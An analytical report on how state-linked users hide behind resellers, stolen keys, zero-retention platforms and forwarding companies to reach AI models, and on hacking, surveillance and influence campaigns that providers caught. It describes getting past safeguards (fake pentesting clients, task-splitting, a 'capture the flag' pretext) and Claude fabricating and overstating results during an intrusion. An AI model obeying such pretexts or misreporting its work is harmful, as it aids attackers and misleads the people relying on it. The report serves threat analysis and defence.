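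The reseller's log is the greater risk to the state, because anyone who had both logs could match them by time and text, find the customer number, and follow the payment to a person. US prosecutors got similar help from email and social media companies in the Bangladesh bank case, but an American warrant has little force against a reseller in the officer's own country. The connection is more likely to come out through the reseller selling its transcripts, a hacker breaking into its systems, or an employee leaking its files, as someone did with i-Soon's.

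### A platform that relied on zero data retention

In the fisheries example, the provider can still read the request a month later. With zero data retention it couldn't, and Anthropic describes a platform that relied on this. In May 2026 an automated Anthropic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application suggested that civilian scientists would do the research, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators found that such a request would normally have gone through a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers, many of them with ties to civilian or military institutions. The researchers were in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access, so the platform sent its traffic through American infrastructure. It also used a zero-data-retention service, which hid the content.

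The platform's developers revealed its customers through their own use of Claude. They did their programming work through unauthorised resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention arrangement, where they openly referred to the academic researchers as customers and discussed their annoyance at Claude's refusals. They also built a mechanism to send other companies' models the requests Claude would refuse, so the provider's filters evidently still affected the platform's users. With zero retention, a provider can refuse a request as it arrives, but its investigators cannot read past requests.

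Banning the accounts had little lasting effect. Anthropic worked with partners to take down the relays and informed governments and other AI companies, but the operator was back within days. Within weeks the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the researchers were still reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention.

This is the best-documented case of a service built to give military-linked users covert access to an American model, though outsiders can't check it because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries. It also falls short of a state covert operation, since Anthropic calls the researchers working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm. They may have wanted only a good model that their country couldn't buy, and concealed their identity to get around a sales restriction. The concealment has the same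 effect on the account record whatever their motive.

### Stolen keys

Anthropic says a stolen customer API key gives the thief "loot", "compute" and "cover". The thief can sell the key to brokers or fraudulent resellers or use it to run work at the owner's expense, and the provider's records attribute that activity to the owner.

A stolen key gives better cover than a false identity in one respect, because the account belongs to a real company with a payment history and the thief's requests are mixed in with the company's legitimate traffic. In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for about a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the traffic blended with the owners' own. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Another criminal broke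 into an AI vendor's testing system, took its keys, and used them to further attack the vendor and to attack unrelated companies.

In these cases the thieves took the keys from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic. Customers often leave keys exposed in public code, mobile apps and websites, where criminals systematically search for them.

None of these thieves was a state service. The cases show that a state could use stolen keys, but not that any state has done so directly. States may be using them indirectly. Brokers sell stolen keys to resellers, who use them until the keys stop working, so a government user who buys access from a reseller may be running on a stolen key without knowing it. The provider's records then point to the company whose key was stolen, and an investigator has to trace the key through the thief, the broker and the reseller to reach the user.

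The owner of a stolen key may not stay under suspicion for long, because it gets the bill, can check its own systems, and can tell the provider that it never sent the requests. The remaining evidence is a record of everything the thief asked, the addresses the requests came from, and signs of the original theft on the owner's computers. Anthropic described in detail what the ShinyHunters affiliates did during those three weeks. Using a stolen key hides the thief's name from the provider, but it also makes the key's owner a second victim with a reason to investigate.

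### AI companies that forward requests

In some cases, the user did not know that the provider was involved. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of illicit distillation, covertly collecting a stronger model's answers on a large scale to train another model. Two of the seven, Moonshot and DeepSeek, allegedly did this partly by forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as their own. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. DeepSeek forwarded requests from selected users who reached its models through outside coding tools.

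Some of those customers worked for governments or on government systems:

- A user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military uploaded surveillance data about one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in the city of Chengdu, and asked Moonshot's Kimi model whether the person was behaving abnormally.
- Engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police used DeepSeek. One tool they built compared people's movements with police records.
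- An IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence used DeepSeek and exposed working login details for a government database.

Anthropic thinks the customers probably didn't know their requests were being forwarded, though it doesn't know whether Moonshot told them. The account records would have named a fake customer, perhaps in Singapore, with no connection to any army or police force, but the text of the requests showed what the users were working on. People probably take fewer precautions with a domestic model than with an American one, and these users gave a foreign company material they would presumably never have sent it knowingly.

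Xiaomi, another of the seven, allegedly saved its customers' conversations and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Those customers never received an answer from Claude, but their words still reached Anthropic's systems.

These are accusations by a company that competes with the accused. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that US security agencies accused Chinese AI companies of systematic distillation in the same week, which supports the wider charge more than the claims about particular police or military users. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected an American accusation that Moonshot distilled US models, and argued that distillation is common in both countries.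 That denial addressed the copying of models, not the forwarding of customers' data.

Chinese regulators seem to have taken the forwarding claim seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the country's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, the regulator summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on these two because of the examples Anthropic had published. Alibaba, whose alleged distillation campaign was far larger, was not the focus, so the regulator appears to be concerned about data leaving China. As of 22 September 2026 the regulator had questioned staff and decided on no penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

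A government could ask a friendly AI company to forward its requests to a foreign model. No published case shows this, and the Chinese investigation suggests that officials there regard the forwarding as a leak.

### What each route hides

All of these arrangements keep the user's real name out of the provider's account record. Most make little difference to the target of an operation, who sees a break-in from the operator's servers or posts from fake accounts, but not the model. Using a contractor does make a difference, because the contractor also stands between the state and the target, and a victim who traces the attack may find only the firm. The public usually learns about a user only if the provider, a court or a leaker discloses it.

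| Route | Who sees the request | What record remains | Who looks guilty at first | From whom it hides the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False name or location | The provider | Invented sign-up details, a VPN or rented server's address, the text | An invented person, often in the wrong country | The provider, until the text gives the user away |
| Contractor or front firm | The provider and the firm | The firm's account and text; contracts and invoices at the firm | The firm | Provider, victim and public may find the firm but not the state behind it |
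| Access reseller | The provider and the reseller | Mixed requests from many users at the provider; the customer's payment, address and text at the reseller | The reseller or an invented account holder | The provider, but not the reseller |
| User's own pool of accounts | Each provider sees a part | Fragments at several providers; a complete log with the user | Invented account holders | The providers |
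| Platform with zero data retention | The platform, and the provider as the request passes | Little or no text at the provider; whatever the platform keeps | The platform's operator | The provider, especially afterwards |
| Stolen API key | The provider | The thief's text and addresses inside the owner's account; the owner's bill | The key's owner | The provider, and the owner until it notices |
| AI company that forwards requests | Both companies | The real customer at the forwarding company; a fake account and the text at the provider | The forwarding company | The provider, by accident, unless the text identifies the user |

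## What have AI companies caught state-linked hackers doing?

Most of these routes hide who is asking, but the provider still receives the requests. Since 2024, AI companies have used those requests to report on what state-linked hackers do with their models. The early cases involved research, translation and help with code. By late 2025, Anthropic had caught a group, which it calls Chinese state-sponsored, using its model to do most of the work of breaking into companies and government agencies.

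### Five groups in February 2024

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* that it had closed the accounts of five hacking groups after exchanging information with Microsoft. Two had links to China (Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon), one to Iran (Crimson Sandstorm), one to North Korea (Emerald Sleet) and one to Russia (Forest Blizzard). The names are Microsoft's, which uses a different weather term for each country.

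The groups mostly looked up public information, translated text, found errors in code and did basic programming. Charcoal Typhoon researched companies and security tools. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Stops Hack Attempts by 5 State-Sponsored Cybercrime Groups* reports that the group also produced text that OpenAI thought was probably for phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful files. Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence group that other companies call Fancy Bear, asked about satellite communication protocols.

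OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking. Microsoft thought the models added little to what hackers could already do with other tools, SecureWorld (2024) reported. A student or an office worker might have made most of the same requests. A question about satellites doesn't identify the person asking as a military intelligence officer, so OpenAI probably couldn't have found the accounts without Microsoft's knowledge of the groups.

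### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that it labelled GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, describes the group's attacks on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

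The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to publicly available security-testing tools. The group's own software divided each attack into small jobs, gave them to several copies of the model, and tracked the results.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and told the model that it was testing a client's defences. Companies do pay people to break into their systems, and the individual steps look much the same whether or not the owner has agreed. The operators also gave each copy of the model only a piece of the job, without the context that would have shown what it was for.

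*From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, explains why Anthropic found this hard to spot. Each request resembled routine security work, and the attack was visible only in the sequence of requests, as the model learned more about a target, got further into its systems and took more data. Anthropic says the length and persistence of the activity eventually triggered its detection systems.

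People and the model divided the work as follows:

- **Choosing targets.** A person entered the name of a target.
- **Looking for a way in.** The model surveyed the target's systems, identified weaknesses and prepared an attack. A person read its findings and decided whether to proceed.
- **Spreading through the network.** After a break-in, the model collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened. People approved access to particularly sensitive ones.
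- **Taking data.** The model searched databases, copied records and sorted them by their value as intelligence. A person decided what to keep.
- **Writing it up.** The model kept detailed notes throughout, so that another operator could take over. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

People stepped in at four to six important decisions in each hacking attempt, according to the trade publication MSSP Alert.

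Anthropic's most quoted figure is its estimate that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical" work, meaning the steps inside an attack, such as scanning a network or copying a database. Anthropic based this on the number, speed and pattern of requests, which at times arrived several per second, faster than anyone could type.

Anthropic also puts the human share at 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort", but doesn't define a unit of effort. In one of its examples, the model spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results, which is about 5 per cent of the total time. Either other stages needed a larger share of human time, or Anthropic was counting something besides hours.

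Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude. If the operators spent weeks building their software, choosing targets and discussing stolen documents, little of that time would appear in Anthropic's records. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how much hands-on hacking the model did, but it doesn't measure how many people the operation needed.

Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its claims, which Irregular thinks slowed the campaign. Anthropic regarded the errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

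Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organisations. It could do this because so much of the hacking had passed through its service. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and it didn't explain how the group had obtained accounts.

### Doubts about the account

Security specialists outside Anthropic soon questioned its report. It contained no indicators of compromise, the file fingerprints, network addresses and similar traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. Anthropic named no victims and did not explain how it had concluded that the group was state-sponsored, which China denied. Outsiders had to trust a company that sells AI and had ended its report by recommending AI to defenders.

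Others doubted how new the operation was, because the group relied on widely available tools of a kind that security testers had been automating for years. Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) partly agree. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they counted 30 attack techniques in the GTG-1002 case, about as many as dozens of less dangerous users had tried. They argue that the operation was new because an agent linked the techniques together and decided what to do next as it went.

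Later disclosures have made this more believable. In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a Chinese group, had tried out a publicly available tool that connects a model to hacking software. The group posed as a security researcher and asked Google's Gemini model to analyse the results of tests against specific targets in the United States. In May Google described a suspected Chinese group using agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. Google has its own records and investigators, so these cases are independent evidence that Chinese groups were working in this way, though they don't confirm any particular break-in by GTG-1002.

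Anthropic has also begun to share more technical evidence. Its September 2026 report included indicators of compromise for several operations, but these concern other groups. The public evidence for GTG-1002 is still Anthropic's own description.

### GTG-20006

Anthropic published indicators for groups including GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking operation that spied mainly on Ukraine and its supporters. Outside evidence supports part of this case, as Microsoft had already described in July 2026 the group's method of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi, under the name CaptiveCrunch.

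Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. The hackers copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it functioned, which revealed its suppliers and an unannounced product.

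To reach individuals, they compromised at least three hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected guests' connections to their own servers, where they tried to install malware on the guests' devices. They were particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. They also took over WhatsApp accounts and changed the settings so that the owners wouldn't notice someone reading their messages. The WhatsApp targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

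Some victims had no connection to the war. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records, and registration data on more than half a million companies, from a government technology authority in North Africa.

GTG-20006 used AI at every stage, but people still chose each target. Most unusually, its agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer could. Attackers normally have to spend time replacing a hacking tool once security software can recognise it. Anthropic says that "at least in theory" capable attackers could now rebuild their tools faster than defenders can respond.

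Anthropic's attribution is more cautious than its description of GTG-1002. It says its findings are "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers the US and British governments say work for Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It bases this on the operator's language, methods and choice of targets.

The targets are good evidence of Russian government interest, because few other buyers would want both Ukrainian drone designs and a retired official's private messages. They are weaker evidence of which service was responsible, because Russian military intelligence would want much the same material, and so would a contractor hoping to sell it to either service.

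### Students in Changsha

State involvement is less clear in the case of GTG-10007. Anthropic traced the operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing at a university in the province. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic doesn't suggest that either company took part.

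The group targeted about fifty organisations. It copied students' personal data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

The group also ran a research programme to find unknown flaws in security products. Its agents examined the products' software, suggested possible weaknesses and tested attacks against copies in the group's lab. One of these efforts identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. Much of this work continued while the operators were away from their computers.

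Anthropic calls this a "sustained espionage operation". It doesn't name a sponsor, and it reports no orders, payments or government contact.

The best evidence of a state connection is a set of thirteen agents that ran on a schedule and collected public documents, including US military material, contract notices and regional defence reporting. Another program summarised and scored the documents in the style of intelligence reports and sent the results to a distribution portal. Students' practice for job interviews would not obviously explain the portal. Anthropic says the collection matched state intelligence priorities. The group also surveyed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia.

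Other facts are evidence against a state client. Anthropic found that the operators did their hands-on hacking only against victims in China, so the Southeast Asian records presumably came from the automated part of the operation. Breaking into Chinese companies is a strange assignment for a foreign intelligence service and carries a risk of arrest at home. The group also kept its working attacks in a private collection, which would help someone find a job or sell the attacks.

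The students may have worked for a government contractor such as i-Soon, collected material in the hope of finding a buyer, or been ambitious amateurs whose interests overlapped with the state's. Knowing who read the portal would probably show which explanation is right, but Anthropic doesn't identify its readers. The published evidence shows only that a Chinese agency would have found some of this work useful.

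### What Google has seen

Google runs Gemini and also investigates break-ins, so it can sometimes match what state-linked hackers asked the model with what they did next. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw an unidentified group use Gemini to look for particular email addresses and passwords. Soon afterwards, the group sent phishing messages to all of those accounts as part of a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. A Chinese group, Temp.HEX, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile information on people in Pakistan, and later added similar targets there to its campaign.

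Much of the use was clerical. The North Korean group UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to research jobs and salaries at defence and security companies. Iran's APT42 gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a character or story likely to get a reply. A Chinese group, UNC795, used it several days a week for help with its code, though Gemini refused its requests to create prohibited tools.

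In February 2026 Google said it had not yet seen state hackers use AI to gain abilities that changed the overall threat. The scale of their AI use grew quickly after that. By May, North Korea's APT45 had sent Gemini thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known software flaws and check attacks that exploited them, which Google thought would be impractical without AI. In September John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro (*We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*) that all such groups had probably benefited from the technology.

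Some groups used Gemini to help hide themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group found APT27, a Chinese group, using it to write software that probably manages a relay network. Such a network passes an attacker's traffic through other devices, in this case probably including mobile routers, so that the attack seems to come from an ordinary home connection. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that another Chinese group, which Google calls Ravine Castle, researched ways to anonymise leaked data before passing it to journalists and social media influencers. By using Gemini, both groups revealed these plans to an American company.

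The Iranian group TEMP.Zagros, also called MuddyWater, used Gemini while posing as a student finishing a university project or someone writing a paper on cybersecurity. When it asked for help with a script, it accidentally revealed the internet address of its control server and the key that encrypted its communications, both of which were still in the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group used these details to disrupt the wider campaign.

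A Chinese group used a more effective pretext with Gemini. After Gemini refused to help it exploit a compromised system, the group said it was taking part in a "capture the flag" contest, in which security enthusiasts break into practice computers. Gemini then gave useful answers, and the group kept using the story. Like the invented clients in the GTG-1002 case, the story hid the purpose of the work, but the group didn't lie to Google about which country it served because it wasn't asked.

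### Malware that queries a model

In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group saw Fancy Bear, the Russian group that had asked OpenAI's models about satellites, attack Ukrainian targets with malware that contacted an AI model while running on the victim's computer. Google calls the group APT28 and named the malware PROMPTSTEAL, while Ukraine's computer emergency team called the malware LAMEHUG. It was the first time Google had seen malware do this in a live operation.

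The malware PROMPTSTEAL used a language model to write its commands instead of containing them, as most malware does. It posed as an image generator, and while the victim was using it, it sent stored requests in plain English to a version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. The malware ran them without checking and sent the results to the attackers' server.

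A Russian intelligence service was using a Chinese model on the computers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models. Google thinks the hackers probably used somebody else's account, through stolen access tokens, which work like API keys.

The host would have learned little from the malware's requests, which were for commands that a system administrator might want. The malware sent the stolen documents to the attackers, not to the model. GTG-1002, by contrast, had Claude read and sort what it stole, so Anthropic could see the theft. But malware that needs a hosted model stops getting commands if the host cancels its tokens. The requests were also stored in the malware, so anyone who captured a copy could read them.

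It is unclear how much the model added, because the commands were simple enough that a skilled group could have written them in advance. The likely advantage is that security software has fewer fixed commands to recognise, although Google hasn't measured that effect.

Other malware of this type is less clearly connected to governments. PROMPTFLUX sent Gemini requests to rewrite its code so that antivirus programs wouldn't recognise it. It was unfinished, and its file names suggested that criminals had made it for money. HONESTCUE requested code that would download more malware, and Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that one person or a small group with modest skills made it.

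Russia-linked hackers have also used AI to prepare malware before an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that two programs used against Ukrainian organisations contained large amounts of AI-written filler to disguise their purpose. One, for example, checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Neither program contacted a model when it ran, so the provider whose model wrote the filler would have had no record of the attacks themselves.

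### A study of 832 banned accounts

Companies choose which cases to publish, and they tend to choose striking ones. Guru and colleagues looked more broadly, at 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each user's requests with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and found 13,873 matches.

Most users wanted help preparing attacks. About 69 per cent used the model to develop tools, usually malware. Only 54 users, or 6.5 per cent, including GTG-1002, used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised computer to others on the same network.

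The researchers also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100. Security analysts often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues instead added scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still scores above zero. The score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

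The share of users with at least a medium score rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. The average score was 46.8, but users who had the model help with lateral movement averaged 56.4. GTG-1002 scored 100, the maximum.

The researchers acknowledge that some of that rise may come from better detection. The sample covers only people whom Anthropic caught and knew enough about to analyse. The finding about lateral movement also results partly from the method, since a model working inside a victim's network will tend to score highly for both contribution and harm.

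More surprisingly, users' technical sophistication correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques a user tried was a similarly weak guide, with a correlation of 0.27. Users who got dangerous help from the model were therefore not necessarily skilled hackers, which makes it harder to recognise a state by the quality of its work.

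The study doesn't show how many of the 832 accounts had links to governments, because Anthropic anonymised the data. It describes the wider group of banned users in which state-linked users appear. Most of that group used Claude to write malware, so a state service doing the same in 2025 would have resembled most other banned users.

### Attacks without a person in the loop

People made the main decisions in GTG-1002, partly because the model's results needed checking. On 16 November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an attack that it believes ran without human involvement at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google named exploit_agent. When a software company publishes a fix, the system compares the old and new versions, infers the flaw, writes an attack and launches it against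 sites that haven't installed the fix.

Mistakes matter less in this kind of operation than they did to GTG-1002. A failed attack on one website hardly matters if the system can move on to the next. A spy trying to get into a particular ministry has fewer chances and more reason to avoid notice. Google found that the new tools are fast but leave many traces, which suits operators who don't mind if the victim discovers the break-in.

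Google didn't link the attack to a state. Its evidence about the operators consists of Russian-language comments in the code, which anyone could have written. The targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Russian intelligence might want access to French media, but so might a criminal who sells passwords.

The same report includes clearer signs of espionage. Google saw hackers use publicly available attack agents against an American aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. It also found a China-linked group building its own automated system, probably for spying.

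Automation may also leave providers with less evidence. Otto notes that exploit_agent combined leading commercial models with models running on the operators' own machines. GTG-1002 sent its work through Claude, and Anthropic could reconstruct the operation from start to finish. If an operator uses the commercial model only for the hardest steps and keeps the targets and stolen data on a private machine, the provider sees much less of the operation.

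## What have AI companies caught in covert influence and surveillance?

Covert influence campaigns have to appear in public, so investigators can look for the posts and estimate how many people saw them. AI companies have sometimes used this to compare a user's plans with what the public saw. Surveillance leaves less evidence because its targets rarely know about it, and most of what is known comes from the companies' own records. The users in these cases range from police and propaganda officials doing their own office work to private firms whose clients nobody has identified.

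### How far a campaign spreads

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence campaigns on a six-step scale that the researcher Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts campaigns by how many platforms and communities they reach, and by who repeats them:

- **Category One:** the campaign stays in one community on one platform.
- **Category Two:** it reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
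- **Category Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- **Category Four:** mainstream media repeat it.
- **Category Five:** celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it.
- **Category Six:** it sets off a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

A campaign of fifty fake accounts that praise one another on X is in Category One. If a national newspaper quotes one of them as an ordinary citizen, the campaign moves to Category Four, even if hardly anyone else has noticed it.

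Nimmo wanted a measure that researchers could apply as soon as they found a campaign, using only what they could observe. The resulting measure shows how far the material spread, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, a think tank at a French business school, argues that influence can be assessed rigorously only by comparing people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the campaign. Neither company has published such a comparison for any of these cases.

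### Officials using the model themselves

In the most direct cases, the user worked in or for a state institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account linked to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked the model to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", which were covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad.

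In mid-October 2025 the user also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and became prime minister that month. The plan involved fake social media accounts and complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

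OpenAI searched for a hashtag from the report and found a few posts on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art-sharing site Pixiv. The most popular cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on one related YouTube channel had more than four. According to the user, the platforms closed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

Other status reports described about 300 operators in one province and similar teams elsewhere. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of them drew more than 300 shares or comments. Officials have reason to exaggerate their achievements, so these poor figures are easier to believe than the user's claims of success.

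The campaigns may have harmed individual dissidents more than those numbers suggest, because silencing one person does not require a large audience. The user described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the activist Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. The user also claimed that operators had provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for his name returned impostors.

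The fake accounts hid the police's role from the public, but OpenAI learned of the programme through the status reports. The user also mentioned teams running Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI found no sign that the posts it traced had been written by ChatGPT, so it probably saw the programme's paperwork but little of its propaganda.

The three Iranian users whose accounts revealed where they worked also did a great deal of planning. Anthropic links one account to the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which has a network of cultural attachés abroad, and another to a provincial propaganda office with a "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in Mashhad. It links the third to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the state's Islamic Propaganda Organization.

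They used Claude to write operating manuals, invent personas and compile databases of targets. One user prepared a nine-part plan for international influence and described the attachés' role as "not to be the narrator, but the director". The material was meant to look like the work of foreign writers, independent news sources or ordinary citizens. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, the Bina operation also attributed false claims to American research institutes, including RAND and Brookings.

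The Mashhad office paid to promote its content on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. The clearest evidence is that the content reached Persian-speaking readers of channels that already supported the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The users worked in six languages and hoped to expand to 20, but Anthropic offers much less evidence that foreigners read the content.

### Foreign operators with local voices

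A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce material for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. The user told the model which pro-Russian and anti-French points to put in each story and how to keep the text from sounding machine-written. The operators also offered places on a Russian state media training course in exchange for airtime on the national broadcaster.

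Anthropic found that the user had also given Claude much of the personnel work. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and wrote criteria for scoring the journalists' work. The operators scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude to recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The user also forged documents from the gendarmerie and the defence ministry. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, and the user switched to stories based on anonymous sources.

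Listeners heard what seemed to be a Central African station. Anthropic concluded that the user was the local media coordinator for Politology, formerly the influence branch of the Russian mercenary company Wagner. It also concluded that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had taken control of Politology in late 2023. Anthropic calls the operation state-directed but doesn't give a confidence level.

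Outside evidence supports this. All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), which draws on 1,400 pages of leaked Politology documents, places the organisation under the SVR and reports that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. In May 2024 the station published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American charity, under a headline about the arrest of an American spy. According to IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026), a leaked draft plan anticipated the SVR's help in placing agents of influence in the leadership of the UN mission there. The SVR may have done less than the plan anticipated.

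Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil* reports a former propagandist's account of invisible intermediaries and cash payments. Anthropic's findings aren't fully independent of this reporting, because the company opened its investigation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner. But the leaked papers and the former propagandist's account are separate from Claude's records.

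Anthropic puts the operation in Category Four, the highest rating among the campaigns it published in September 2026, because the station broadcast the content daily and local news outlets carried it. Nimmo's fourth category is for campaigns that break out of social media into the mainstream press. This campaign had a radio station from the start, which Wagner had founded years earlier, and that partly explains the rating.

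The operation that Anthropic links to UAE officials targeted a smaller and more powerful audience. The user gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and a standing mission to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement founded in Egypt. Sudan mattered because UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that has been at war with Sudan's army since April 2023, as Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) explains. The UAE denies supporting the group.

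Claude compiled dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs (independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council) who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. It also profiled 18 members of the European Parliament. The user used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and had Claude write complete testimony for two named people, to make the council think it was hearing from independent local witnesses. The user's internal reports called the fake social media network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset".

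Anthropic has high confidence in the link to UAE officials but is less clear about what the operation achieved. In its summary of trends, it describes ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its detailed account it says it cannot confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

It rates the operation Category Three because the fake accounts were active on several platforms. The rating is a poor measure of the testimony's importance, since convincing a few diplomats might matter more than getting a million views. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that need to go viral and works less well for those that don't need wide exposure.

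### Firms for hire

Influence-for-hire firms run covert campaigns for clients, who may or may not be governments. An early case involving AI is STOIC, an Israeli company that managed political campaigns. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), the firm used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments, and to invent people of various ages and locations who could post them. It also ran four websites that posed as activist groups.

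Some of STOIC's fake accounts that had posted about Canada later posted about the United States, India or Israel's trade union federation. Several accounts used the same profile picture, and sometimes two accounts with the same face replied to the same post. Hardly anyone engaged with the material except the firm's own accounts. OpenAI identified the firm but not its clients.

OpenAI stopped five covert operations, including STOIC's, in the three months to May 2024. It reported in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that none of them appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its services.

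Anthropic found that in 2025 LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 invented news sites, used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and signed them with the names of nonexistent journalists. More than 250 fake X accounts commented on the articles. The operators sometimes rewrote one story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

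The sites looked independent, but their shared hosting setup connected them to one operator. On 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) and Rwanda within three minutes. Anthropic thinks one or more customers may have had a stake in the conflict, citing 318 articles on the DRC, most of which supported the Congolese government. These make up less than 4 per cent of the known output. Better evidence is that, in the first few weeks, most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts had some connection to the DRC. A government or a mining investor might have paid for the work, but Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the network. Most articles drew little response.

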